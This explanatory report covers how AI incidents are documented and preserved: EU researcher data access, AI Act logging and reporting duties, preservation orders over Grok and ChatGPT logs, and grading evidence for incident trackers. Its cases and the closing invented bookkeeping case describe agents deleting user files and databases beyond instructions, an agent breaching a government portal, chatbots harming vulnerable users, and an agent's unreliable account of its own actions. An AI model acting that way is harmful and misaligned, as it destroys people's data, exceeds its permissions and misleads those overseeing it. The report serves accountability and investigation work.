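| Grok's sexualised images on X, with the prompts | Yes. X is a very large service, and the images raise risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors |
| Images that users made privately in Grok's own app | Doubtful. The Commission has designated X but not the app |
| ChatGPT conversations about self-harm | From January 2027, if the chat function counts |
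| Posts on X about coding agents made by other companies | Doubtful. The risk doesn't stem from X |
| Logs of the Replit agent that deleted Lemkin's database | No. Neither Replit nor Anthropic runs a very large service |

Even within a very large service, a request about one event is hard to justify, because the researcher has to explain what it would reveal about a wider risk. Requests are better suited to establishing how often something happens. Mengesha and colleagues, for instance, could only roughly estimate the number of conversations about suicide that chatbots handle badly. A vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for the actual number of such conversations in the EU and a sample of the replies. The sample would still need careful privacy protection, but the count would not identify anyone.

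The people who usually document AI incidents may not qualify for access. Journalists can apply, but they can get non-public data only if they belong to a research organisation, and most newsrooms don't count as one. Paragraph 12 requires no affiliation, but applicants must be independent of commercial interests, which a newspaper that sells subscriptions might struggle to show. A non-profit tracker has a better chance under paragraph 12 if it can present its work as research on systemic risks in the EU. It could then use the data only for that research, which would be hard to reconcile with running a public database that anyone can download.

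Researchers don't have to be based in the EU, according to Bruns, so the London think tank could apply if it found a suitable question. But its findings would have to concern risks in the EU, and many posts on X don't reveal where their authors live.

### The UK and the United States

British researchers have no equivalent right in the UK. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make rules requiring online services to share information with independent researchers studying online safety, but researchers gain no access under the Act until ministers make those rules.

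An expert taskforce spent a year gathering evidence on what a British system should look like. It concluded in September that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou (2026), the report's lead author, gives an example in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Meta has agreed, subject to a court's approval, to new protections for American teenagers, and the British government expects similar ones for the UK. Without access to data, independent researchers would struggle to establish whether these protections work.

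The taskforce dealt with social media. A British system limited to social media would have the same gap the DSA had before it covered ChatGPT. It could help with an incident like Grok's images on X, but not with a failure in a private chatbot session.

US senators proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021. It would have required large platforms to give researchers data for projects approved by the National Science Foundation, a federal funding agency. Congress has not passed it, so American researchers who want a legal right to platform data have to use the EU's Digital Services Act, which grants access only for research on risks in the EU.

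## When must companies keep and disclose records of an AI incident?

A researcher who applies for a company's data under the Digital Services Act cannot stop the company from deleting it while the application is pending. Some other laws require companies to keep logs and report incidents as a matter of routine. Others let a court or regulator respond to an incident with a preservation order, which forbids the company from deleting specified records.

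As of December 2026, companies' routine duties to keep and disclose records are weaker than they appear. The EU has postponed its rules on logs until at least December 2027, and most incident reports go to officials who don't have to publish them. Preservation orders work faster, but they can't recover what a company has already deleted. A broad order can also make a company keep the private chats of millions of people who have no connection to the case.

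### Logs under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III covers AI for uses such as hiring, education, policing, migration control and access to essential services, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot or coding agent usually belongs to neither group, so the Act's logging rules would not have helped Lemkin.

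*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result.

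After a wrongful arrest, those records would give an investigator the photo and the name of the officer who approved the match. For a hiring system, the article leaves the developer to decide much more of what to record. It doesn't expressly require records of the model version, the system prompt or the reasoning trace, all of which Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs.

Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy) requires providers, the firms that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. *Article 26* (the European Commission's text) gives deployers the same duty. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a hospital whose supplier hosts the system may have no logs to keep. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

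Six months is much longer than the 30 days that some AI companies keep their logs by default. It may still be too short for a job applicant who is rejected by an AI system in January and first hears of a pattern of discrimination in the autumn. Neither article pauses the retention period when an incident occurs.

Article 26 also requires police to delete some data. Police who use face recognition on recorded footage to look for a suspect generally need authorisation within 48 hours. If a judge or other authority refuses it, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. Deletion protects the person they were looking for but also removes part of the evidence of an improper search. The police file must still document that the search took place.

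### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened. A provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or probably did. The text of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also sets outer limits:

- *Two days* for a widespread breach of EU law protecting individuals, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
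- *Ten days* for a death.
- *Fifteen days* for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or property.

The reporting deadline is counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Under a rule like this, a company that took two months to notice what its agent did, as OpenAI did, would still be on time if it reported within two weeks of noticing. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

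The company must then investigate without delay. Until it has told the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". This is the closest the Act comes to a rule against disturbing the scene of an accident, but it covers only investigations, and it is unclear whether an urgent repair counts as one. The same paragraph requires corrective action, which gives a company a reason to patch first. The restriction also ends once the company has informed the authorities. A careful company would save a copy of the system before changing it, but the article doesn't require this or mention logs.

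The public has no right to see the report. The regulator must notify the European Commission of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the regulator. Under the amendments, some reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest AI developers. It handles most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and systems built into very large online services. When the AI Office finds a breach, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and any penalty. An outsider might therefore learn about an incident at the end of a case, possibly years later.

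### Which of these rules apply now?

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The rules will apply to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028. The Act therefore does not yet require any company to keep logs of high-risk AI systems.

It is harder to say when Article 73 applies, because the EU did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that providers of most Annex I products have had to report since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't list the duty among those that started that day. The Commission published its draft guidance and reporting template in September 2025, but according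 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it had not issued the final guidance by this summer.

The reporting duty in Article 73 is in force, but the amended Article 111 suggests that it doesn't yet apply to any high-risk system in use today. Article 111 exempts systems put on the market before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A system whose design stays the same could therefore remain exempt for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. No court has ruled on this reading, and a provider that wanted to be safe would report anyway.

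The amendments also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent rules on logs and incident reports for machines such as industrial robots.

### The most capable general-purpose models

Chatbots are better covered by a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

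Article 55 doesn't set reporting deadlines in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies can also show in other ways that they comply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists the code's deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

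The contents are much closer to what an investigator needs than anything in a news article. The company must describe the chain of events, the model involved, the harm and the company's response. It must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguard that failed. In response to a draft of the code, Ezell and colleagues complained that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on.

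Companies must keep this documentation for at least five years, but it isn't the same as the raw logs. To cover evidence, for example, the initial report needs only "a description of material available". A company could presumably describe a log and let it expire, and its documentation would still be complete. The root cause analysis gives the company a reason to keep relevant extracts, but the company chooses which ones.

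According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories to the code must monitor outside sources, including media reports and incident databases, and give users a clear way to report incidents. A well-documented entry in an incident tracker's public database could therefore alert a company to an incident and start its reporting period. The tracker would not see the resulting report, because the code doesn't require anyone to publish it.

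### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

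The definition is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control over a model, but only if either leads to death or injury. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The death of one teenager after months of conversations with a chatbot would not normally qualify, although the EU code gives companies ten days to report such a death if they reasonably suspect the model was involved. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't qualify either, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI. The law does not cover capable models trained with less computing power.

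New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. Neither state's law sets a general minimum period for keeping records of users' sessions.

| Rule | Report goes to | Deadline | Does it apply in December 2026? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National regulator or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Disputed | No report; AI Office decisions on breaches |
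| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Yes, for signatories | No report |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Yes | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | Yearly reports by the office |

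California exempts the individual reports from its public records law. One fair reason is that companies may write more frankly in private. But people who track incidents can't match an anonymised yearly total to the incidents they already know about, so they can't tell how many they missed. Publishing the date, the model and the type of harm a few months later would reveal much less than publishing the full report.

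### The orders to keep Grok's records

On 8 January 2026, eight days after the surge in Grok's sexualised images began, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data related to Grok until the end of the year. According to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*, this widened an earlier order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content.

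X could still take images down under the order, because a company can remove a picture from public view and keep a copy. The Commission opened an investigation separately, on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok's functions, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report before deploying them. Internal emails and test results are the best evidence on both points, but the order preserves them for the Commission and gives victims and researchers no access.

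The order expires on 31 December 2026. Unless the Commission extends it, X could then delete any Grok records it has no other duty to keep. The Commission has already widened one order to X, so it could presumably extend this one.

The AI Office has its own power to make companies retain data, and it can act on a complaint before opening a formal investigation. Grok comes under the AI Office because it is built into a very large platform. But this power would be a poor substitute because it covers only data needed to check compliance with the AI Act, and the Act's ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images began to apply on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the surge. The amending regulation also restricts the use of information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other, unless the company agrees.

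A demand from California could last longer. On 16 January the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a letter calling on it to preserve prompts, images and posts. Outside researchers had lacked the prompts most. The letter isn't a court order, but American law requires a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit to keep the relevant evidence, with no fixed end date. A letter from an attorney general makes it hard for a company to claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit.

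The penalties for failing to keep records depend heavily on intent. In federal courts, a judge can order measures to make up for lost electronic evidence if a company failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and nothing can replace it. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company will usually face no penalty for a log that expired on schedule before anyone complained. A person harmed by an AI system should therefore write to the company within days, identify the account, the time and the conversation, and ask it to suspend deletion.

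### ChatGPT's logs in the New York Times case

The broadest preservation order over chatbot records so far came from a copyright suit. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training on their articles without permission and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. The publishers wanted logs to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and worried that people who used it to bypass a paywall would be especially likely to delete the conversation.

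On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them, along with "temporary" chats that users had expected to disappear. The order affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not customers on the Enterprise plan or with a zero-retention agreement. A user who asked to intervene called the order a mass surveillance programme, but Wang rejected the comparison and refused the request.

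OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an order the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to store the logs it had already saved and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The publishers then asked OpenAI to disclose a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size, but later wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations relevant to the case. It said that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the dispute. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample in November, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. The judges thought that removing identifying details and limiting who could read the logs under a protective order protected users well enough. Stein also noted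 that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

The sample came from the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. The publishers could probably have obtained much the same sample even if OpenAI had not stored everybody's deleted chats for months. But they couldn't have known that in May, and the hold protected against the possibility that the deleted chats differed from the ones OpenAI ordinarily kept.

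### Chat logs after a death

In wrongful-death suits, the family's access to evidence depends on whose chatbot account it was. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them when they sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. The conversations show what the chatbot wrote, but only OpenAI's records could show what happened to those flags and whether any person saw them.

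OpenAI replied in November that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and filed fuller transcripts with the court under seal. Sealing the transcripts protects the dead teenager's privacy, but the public can see only the excerpts that each side chose.

Suzanne Adams's estate had much less evidence. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Adams was not the user, so her estate had no account to search. It relied on videos Soelberg had posted online of his conversations with ChatGPT, and alleged in its December 2025 complaint that OpenAI refused to provide the full history.

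A company shouldn't hand over one person's chats to anyone who claims to have been harmed because of them. A court can order disclosure once a suit is under way, but the plaintiffs first need enough evidence to avoid dismissal. In the Adams case, that evidence was public only because the killer had published it.

The New York Times order happened to be in force when Adams died, so OpenAI should still have had any conversations Soelberg might have deleted that summer, even though the lawsuit behind the order was about newspaper articles. The best argument for broad holds is that nobody knows in advance which records will matter.

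### Users' right to delete

The objection to broad holds is that nearly everyone they affect is uninvolved in the case. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, and the conversations they chose to delete were probably more sensitive than average. Each stored copy can leak, and other litigants can ask for it. People who know that deletion may not work will be more reluctant to ask a chatbot about an illness or a violent partner.

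EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased and forbids companies from keeping it longer than they need. The right to erasure doesn't apply to data needed to bring or defend a legal claim. This exception easily covers one complainant's session, but it is a poor fit for keeping everyone's deleted chats for a copyright case in another country. A foreign court order is not in itself a legal basis for keeping data under EU law, so a company can be ordered by a foreign court to keep records that an EU regulator objects to it keeping.

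Sometimes the person harmed wants the evidence destroyed. The Commission's order to X covers all data related to Grok, which on its face includes the sexualised images. A woman whose photo Grok edited may want the image deleted from X's servers as well as its pages, even though it may be the best proof of what happened to her. X could keep the prompt, the time and the account, and seal the image until she or a court decides whether to delete it. The argument for deleting test results, filter settings and staff emails about a known fault is much weaker, because they contain little or no information about users.

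### Narrower ways to preserve evidence

**Holding flagged sessions.** A company could keep a session longer only if a safety filter flags it or someone complains. Anthropic's policy for violations of its usage rules is already somewhat similar. To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 cause serious harm. Its filter flags 10,000 sessions, including 80 of the harmful ones. Users report half of the 20 harmful sessions the filter misses, along with about 1,000 harmless ones.

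| What the company keeps | Sessions kept per day | Harmful sessions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Flagged sessions | 10,000 | 80 |
| Flagged and reported sessions | about 11,000 | 90 |
| A random 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 on average |

Keeping flagged and reported sessions would preserve 90% of the evidence and leave about 99.9% of sessions on their normal deletion schedule. The weakness is that the company designs the filter. Neither the filter nor the user recognised the ten lost sessions as harmful, and a company with a poor filter would lose many more. Complaints are an essential second way to identify sessions to keep, and a complaint should trigger the hold automatically, before any employee decides whether the complaint has merit.

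A random sample of de-identified logs is nearly useless for preserving a particular session but excellent for measuring how often something happens. If OpenAI had 20 billion logs, a given conversation had a one in a thousand chance of being among the 20 million in the New York Times sample. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear in that sample about 200 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 14%. The sample would also include failures that the filter had missed, so an outsider could use it to check the filter.

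Removing names and email addresses doesn't make a conversation anonymous. Somebody who mentions a rare illness, an employer and a small town may still be easy to identify. Reviewers should work in a secure environment, as vetted researchers can under the EU's Digital Services Act, and take away only counts and redacted extracts.

Under **sealed escrow**, the company encrypts the records of a disputed session and an independent body holds the key. Nobody reads the records unless a court, a regulator or the user asks. If nobody asks within a fixed period, the body destroys the key. The records should include the chat, as well as the logs and system details that Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to retain for investigators.

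Escrow solves the timing problem best because it lets a company save a record quickly, even if deciding who may read it takes months. It still requires trust, since the company creates the file and a dishonest one could leave something out. The holder of the keys would also be an obvious target for hackers. The cost should be modest if the escrow covers thousands of disputed sessions a day, but it would be very hard to justify for all 10 million.

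## What standard of evidence should an incident tracker apply?

An incident tracker should accept weak reports and grade the evidence for each fact separately. Unlike courts and regulators, trackers can't order a company to produce its records, so their editors mostly work with what users and journalists have published, and some of that is fake. A tracker would miss most incidents if it demanded proof of everything, and would record events that never happened if it accepted every screenshot.

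### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

Google launched AI Overviews in its search results on 14 May 2024. Users were soon sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One appeared to show Google suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) originally treated it as real. The newspaper corrected the article on 24 May, citing a Google spokeswoman who said somebody had faked the result. On 28 May The New Daily (2024), an Australian news site, was still reporting it as real.

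The AI Incident Database's copy of the New York Times article includes the correction. If an editor had saved the article before the correction, the database would have stored the false claim with a respected newspaper as its source.

Google (2024) said that AI Overviews answers about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars "never appeared", but acknowledged that the feature had recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, which sounded just as unlikely. A reporter had independently confirmed the advice about rocks, according to Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*. Editors therefore couldn't have told the real screenshots from the fakes by how plausible they sounded.

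Google advised people who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. That is a good test on the same day, but Google had already made more than a dozen changes to the system when it gave this advice, including limits on satirical sources. By then, a search would probably not have reproduced the rock advice, even though that answer was real.

The public evidence that the depression result was fake comes mainly from Google, which had an obvious interest in saying so. Its denial is still fairly credible because Google admitted to several embarrassing results in the same statement. An earlier comment from its spokeswoman was less useful because it grouped doctored examples with ones that Google "couldn't reproduce".

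### Better fakes, and a real leak that people called fake

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a search result without AI by editing the page's text in their browser before taking the screenshot. AI has also made supporting documents much easier to fake.

In January 2026 a Reddit user claiming to be a software engineer wrote that a food delivery app gave its drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who would accept bad ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how its reporter, Casey Newton, asked the user for proof and received a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page technical document full of charts and formulas. The document fooled Newton at first, but Google's Gemini found a Google watermark in the photo, showing that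 AI had generated or edited it, and a former engineer at a ride-sharing company pointed out mistakes in the document. When Newton asked for a name, the source ended the conversation.

Newton observes that a long, technical document would once have been credible largely because it would have taken so long to forge. Editors can no longer treat length or technical detail as a sign of authenticity. A detected watermark is strong evidence that material is AI-generated, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of authenticity because many forgeries never had a watermark.

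A capture can be accurate and still mislead readers about who wrote the text. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, where viral posts in early 2026 seemed to show agents planning to communicate in private. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher looked into three of the most viral screenshots and found that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, while the third showed a post that did not exist. A capture of the site would have exposed the third screenshot as fake, but it would not have revealed the human marketing behind the other two.

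People also dismiss real incidents as fakes. After part of the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code leaked in 2026, a post on X claimed the company had "just confirmed" the leak was an April Fools' stunt. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that an Anthropic spokesperson had acknowledged the error and someone had taken steps to get the code removed from GitHub. Editors should therefore record a company's confirmation only if it comes from the company itself or from a journalist who spoke to it.

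### What human rights investigators and courts do

Human rights investigators have dealt with unreliable online material for years. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a manual from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), sets out how to collect, preserve and verify it.

When collecting a page that may become evidence in court, an investigator should save at least its web address, its HTML source code and a dated screenshot of the whole page. Ideally, the investigator also saves the images and videos as separate files, relevant comments, any metadata, the name of the collector and a hash (a short code computed from the file). If a page is likely to disappear, the investigator should save the best version available at once and look for a better one later.

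The investigator preserves the material by setting aside an untouched original and working only on copies. The protocol recommends at least three copies on two types of storage, with one kept in a different place. A written chain of custody records who has held the material, when, and what they did to it.

Verification covers the source, the file and the content. The food delivery hoax had problems in all three, since the account was new, the badge was AI-generated and an experienced engineer found the document implausible. The protocol also warns about circular reporting, in which several publications appear to confirm a claim but all got it from the same place. The New Daily's article, for example, did nothing to confirm the New York Times' original version.

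The protocol notes that "authenticity" means different things in archiving and in law. Archivists consider an item authentic if nobody has changed it since its collection, even if it was fake to begin with, whereas courts consider it authentic if it is what the person presenting it says it is.

US federal courts set a low bar for authentication. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, which can be the testimony of a witness who knows about it. Rule 902(14), quoted in *How two new rules for self-authentication will save you time and money*, lets a qualified person certify in writing that data is a true copy of what was on a device or in a file, usually by comparing hashes. The certificate replaces a witness in court but doesn't show that the original's contents were true.

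Trackers shouldn't adopt the courts' low bar without the courts' other safeguards. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the other side can cross-examine the witness and demand more documents. An anonymous person who sends a tracker a screenshot faces none of this. Even in court, the safeguards may not be enough. In a forthcoming article, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier argue that the rules assume people can tell real media from synthetic media, or at least notice when they can't, according to the abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026).

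The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the US rules, has drafted a procedure for suspected deepfakes. A party that calls an item an AI fake would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee has paused the draft because courts have seen few such disputes. Only fifteen judges in a survey reported handling one. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are close to shelving the wider project on AI evidence.

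The draft is still a good model for how a tracker should treat a company's denial. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes similar guidance for Canadian judges. The guidance warns about fakes presented as genuine and about the "liar's dividend", the benefit dishonest people get from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. In one Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

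### How hashes and timestamps work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible codes, so nobody can realistically alter a file and keep the same code.

A hash by itself doesn't show when the file existed, and anyone who controls both the file and the stored hash can replace them together. A trusted timestamp solves both problems:

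1. The tracker computes the hash of a capture.
2. It sends the hash, but not the file, to a timestamping service.
3. The service adds the current time and signs the combination with a secret key.
4. The tracker stores the signed result with the capture.
5. Later, anyone can compute the file's hash again, compare it with the signed one, and check the signature with the service's public key.

If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the file existed by the stated time and nobody has changed it since. The service never receives the file, so the method also works for private transcripts. A tracker with hundreds of captures a day can timestamp a single list of their hashes.

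A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since capture, but not that its contents were accurate. If someone fakes a screenshot at noon and timestamps it at one o'clock, the timestamp proves that the fake existed by one o'clock. It doesn't show who made the file, when the event happened, or whether somebody altered the page before capturing it. A capture by an independent archive helps rule out such alteration, as long as the archive is reliable.

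Two copies of a file or page can have different hashes even if nobody tampered with either. Platforms compress images when users upload them, so the copy on X will usually have a different hash from the one on the user's phone, even if the pictures look identical. A web page can produce a new hash on every visit because its advertisements change.

### Five grades of evidence

The scale below combines the Berkeley Protocol, the US evidence rules and the cases above, and is not a published standard. It applies to one fact at a time, whereas Shaffer Shane and colleagues' 0 to 9 rubric scores the evidence in a whole post. The AI Incident Database's "known" and "potential" labels cover only technical causes.

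| Grade | Evidence | Did it happen? | What caused it? | How often does it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim only | Somebody says so | No support | No support |
| 2 | Screenshot | Possibly | No support | No support |
| 3 | Share link or screen recording, with a capture | Probably | Shows some of the prompts and actions that led up to it | Probably at least once |
| 4 | Independent corroboration | Yes, if the sources are truly independent | Can support or rule out particular explanations | At least once; a rate only from repeated tests |
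| 5 | Logs or company confirmation | Yes | Logs often help; a bare admission doesn't | Only with full counts or a random sample of sessions |

A report can skip grades. Two colleagues who separately saw a hospital system recommend the wrong dose can corroborate each other without a screenshot. A screenshot stays at grade 2 no matter how many times people repost it.

Grade 3 covers evidence of uneven quality. Shaffer Shane and colleagues value share links because they provide long transcripts, and screenshots because they can show agents working outside a chat window. A screen recording can do both, but the user may have altered the page before recording. The recording is more convincing if it shows the user reloading the page.

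Independence is also hard to establish. Suppose one in five screenshots of a certain kind is fake. If two strangers each post their own and decide separately whether to fake it, the chance that both are fake is 1 in 25. But in May 2024 people were competing to post the most outlandish answers, so one popular fake could easily have inspired the next. Editors should check whether the second report came before the first one spread, or contains details that a copycat couldn't have known.

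An incident tracker shouldn't lower a report's grade just because the company calls it fake. If the company gives a specific reason that others can check, the tracker should mark the fact as disputed and look for better evidence. A failed attempt to reproduce the problem is a poor reason to doubt the report, because a rare fault often won't recur.

A company's denial is more credible when the company also admits something. In June 2024, a viral post on X seemed to show a Russian troll account that had run out of ChatGPT credits. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concludes that the message could not have come from OpenAI's models, but acknowledges that the same account had used them to write earlier posts. Trackers should keep refuted reports and mark them clearly, so that an editor who sees the same story later can find out that it was refuted.

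Google said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Only Google could have calculated this figure, but the figure doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong. Advice to eat a rock may not violate any content policy, and counting unique queries gives a question typed by one person the same weight as one typed by a million.

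Mengesha and colleagues rank methods for estimating how often harm happens. Direct measurement from an authoritative source is best, followed by combining several partial sources, then by asking experts for a range. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst should give no estimate.

They also treat the number of recorded incidents as a minimum for the true total. This is valid only if the records are genuine and contain no duplicates. If 10 of a tracker's 40 entries are hoaxes, the true number could be 30. Trackers should base such minimums on facts at grade 4 or 5.

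### The minimum record

These ten fields would let a later reader check the grade an editor gave:

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Original address | The full web address of the post, page or share link, not just the site's name |
| Capture | The page's code, a full-page screenshot, and any images or videos as separate files |
| Hash | One for each file, with the name of the hash function and a trusted timestamp |
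| Time | When the event happened, when the source appeared and when the collector saved it, each with its time zone |
| Collector | Who saved it, with which tool, and everyone who has held the original since |
| Model and version | What the user selected and, if known, what actually answered; otherwise "unknown" |
| Prompts | Everything the user entered, including files and account settings, with any gaps marked |
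| Edits | Every crop, translation or redaction, with the editor's name and a hash of the new version |
| Deletion status | The last date the source was online, the first date it wasn't, and the error message |
| Confidence | A grade for each fact, with the reason and the date of the last change |

The AI Incident Database already has some of these fields, and software can fill in most of the technical ones. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the International Criminal Court's protocol requires some similar details for digital evidence: a chronological chain of custody, the source's identity, and information about the original author and recipient.

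The confidence field takes the most work because a person has to make a judgement and revise it. Editors will sometimes disagree, so it would help if two of them occasionally graded the same reports independently. Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits of incident databases for misreported and misclassified entries, and these audits could include the confidence grades.

### An invented case, from first post to company reply

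Ana, a bookkeeper, asks an AI agent on her computer to remove duplicate invoices. At 9.50 on Monday morning she posts on X that the agent has wiped a client's folder. A tracker's editor saves the post with a hash and a timestamp. In the tracker's entry, the editor lists the deletion at grade 1 and writes only that a user has reported it.

An hour later Ana posts a screenshot in which the agent apologises for deleting 2,300 files "without permission". The screenshot raises the deletion to grade 2. The apology is not reliable evidence of the cause, and the agent may have invented the figure. AI Investigations, a website with practical guides for people who respond to AI incidents, treats an agent's statements about itself as artefacts rather than testimony, and advises against asking the agent for an explanation at this stage.

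The editor asks Ana to stop the agent from doing more damage without closing the session, because shutting it down can destroy evidence. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's passwords and access keys first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and killing it only as a last resort. The editor also asks her to copy the session files to another disk and to write to the company asking it to keep its logs.

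That evening Ana sends a share link and a recording of the session, and an independent archive saves the link. The transcript shows that the agent ran a delete command at 9.31 and that Ana's instruction, "clear out everything we don't need", was vaguer than her post suggested. The deletion is now at grade 3. The editor also asks whether the agent could have altered the session files.

On Wednesday Ana's backup provider, a separate company, sends her its log. It shows that 2,140 files disappeared between 9.31 and 9.33. The log doesn't identify what deleted them, but the times match that of the command in the transcript. The log therefore corroborates the deletion and corrects the number of files deleted.

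Ana deletes her post on Thursday after strangers mock her for not being more careful. The tracker records the date of the deletion, removes her name and the link from the public entry, and keeps the saved copy sealed. The entry doesn't lose any evidence, because the editor saved the post on the first day.

The company replies two weeks later, confirming the deletion and identifying the model version. It says the agent followed a shortcut in the duplicates folder that led to the originals, and that this affects "fewer than 0.01% of sessions".

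| Fact | Monday morning | Monday evening | Wednesday | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted files | Grade 1 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
| Number of files | Unknown | 2,300 (grade 2) | 2,140 (grade 4) | 2,140 (grade 4) |
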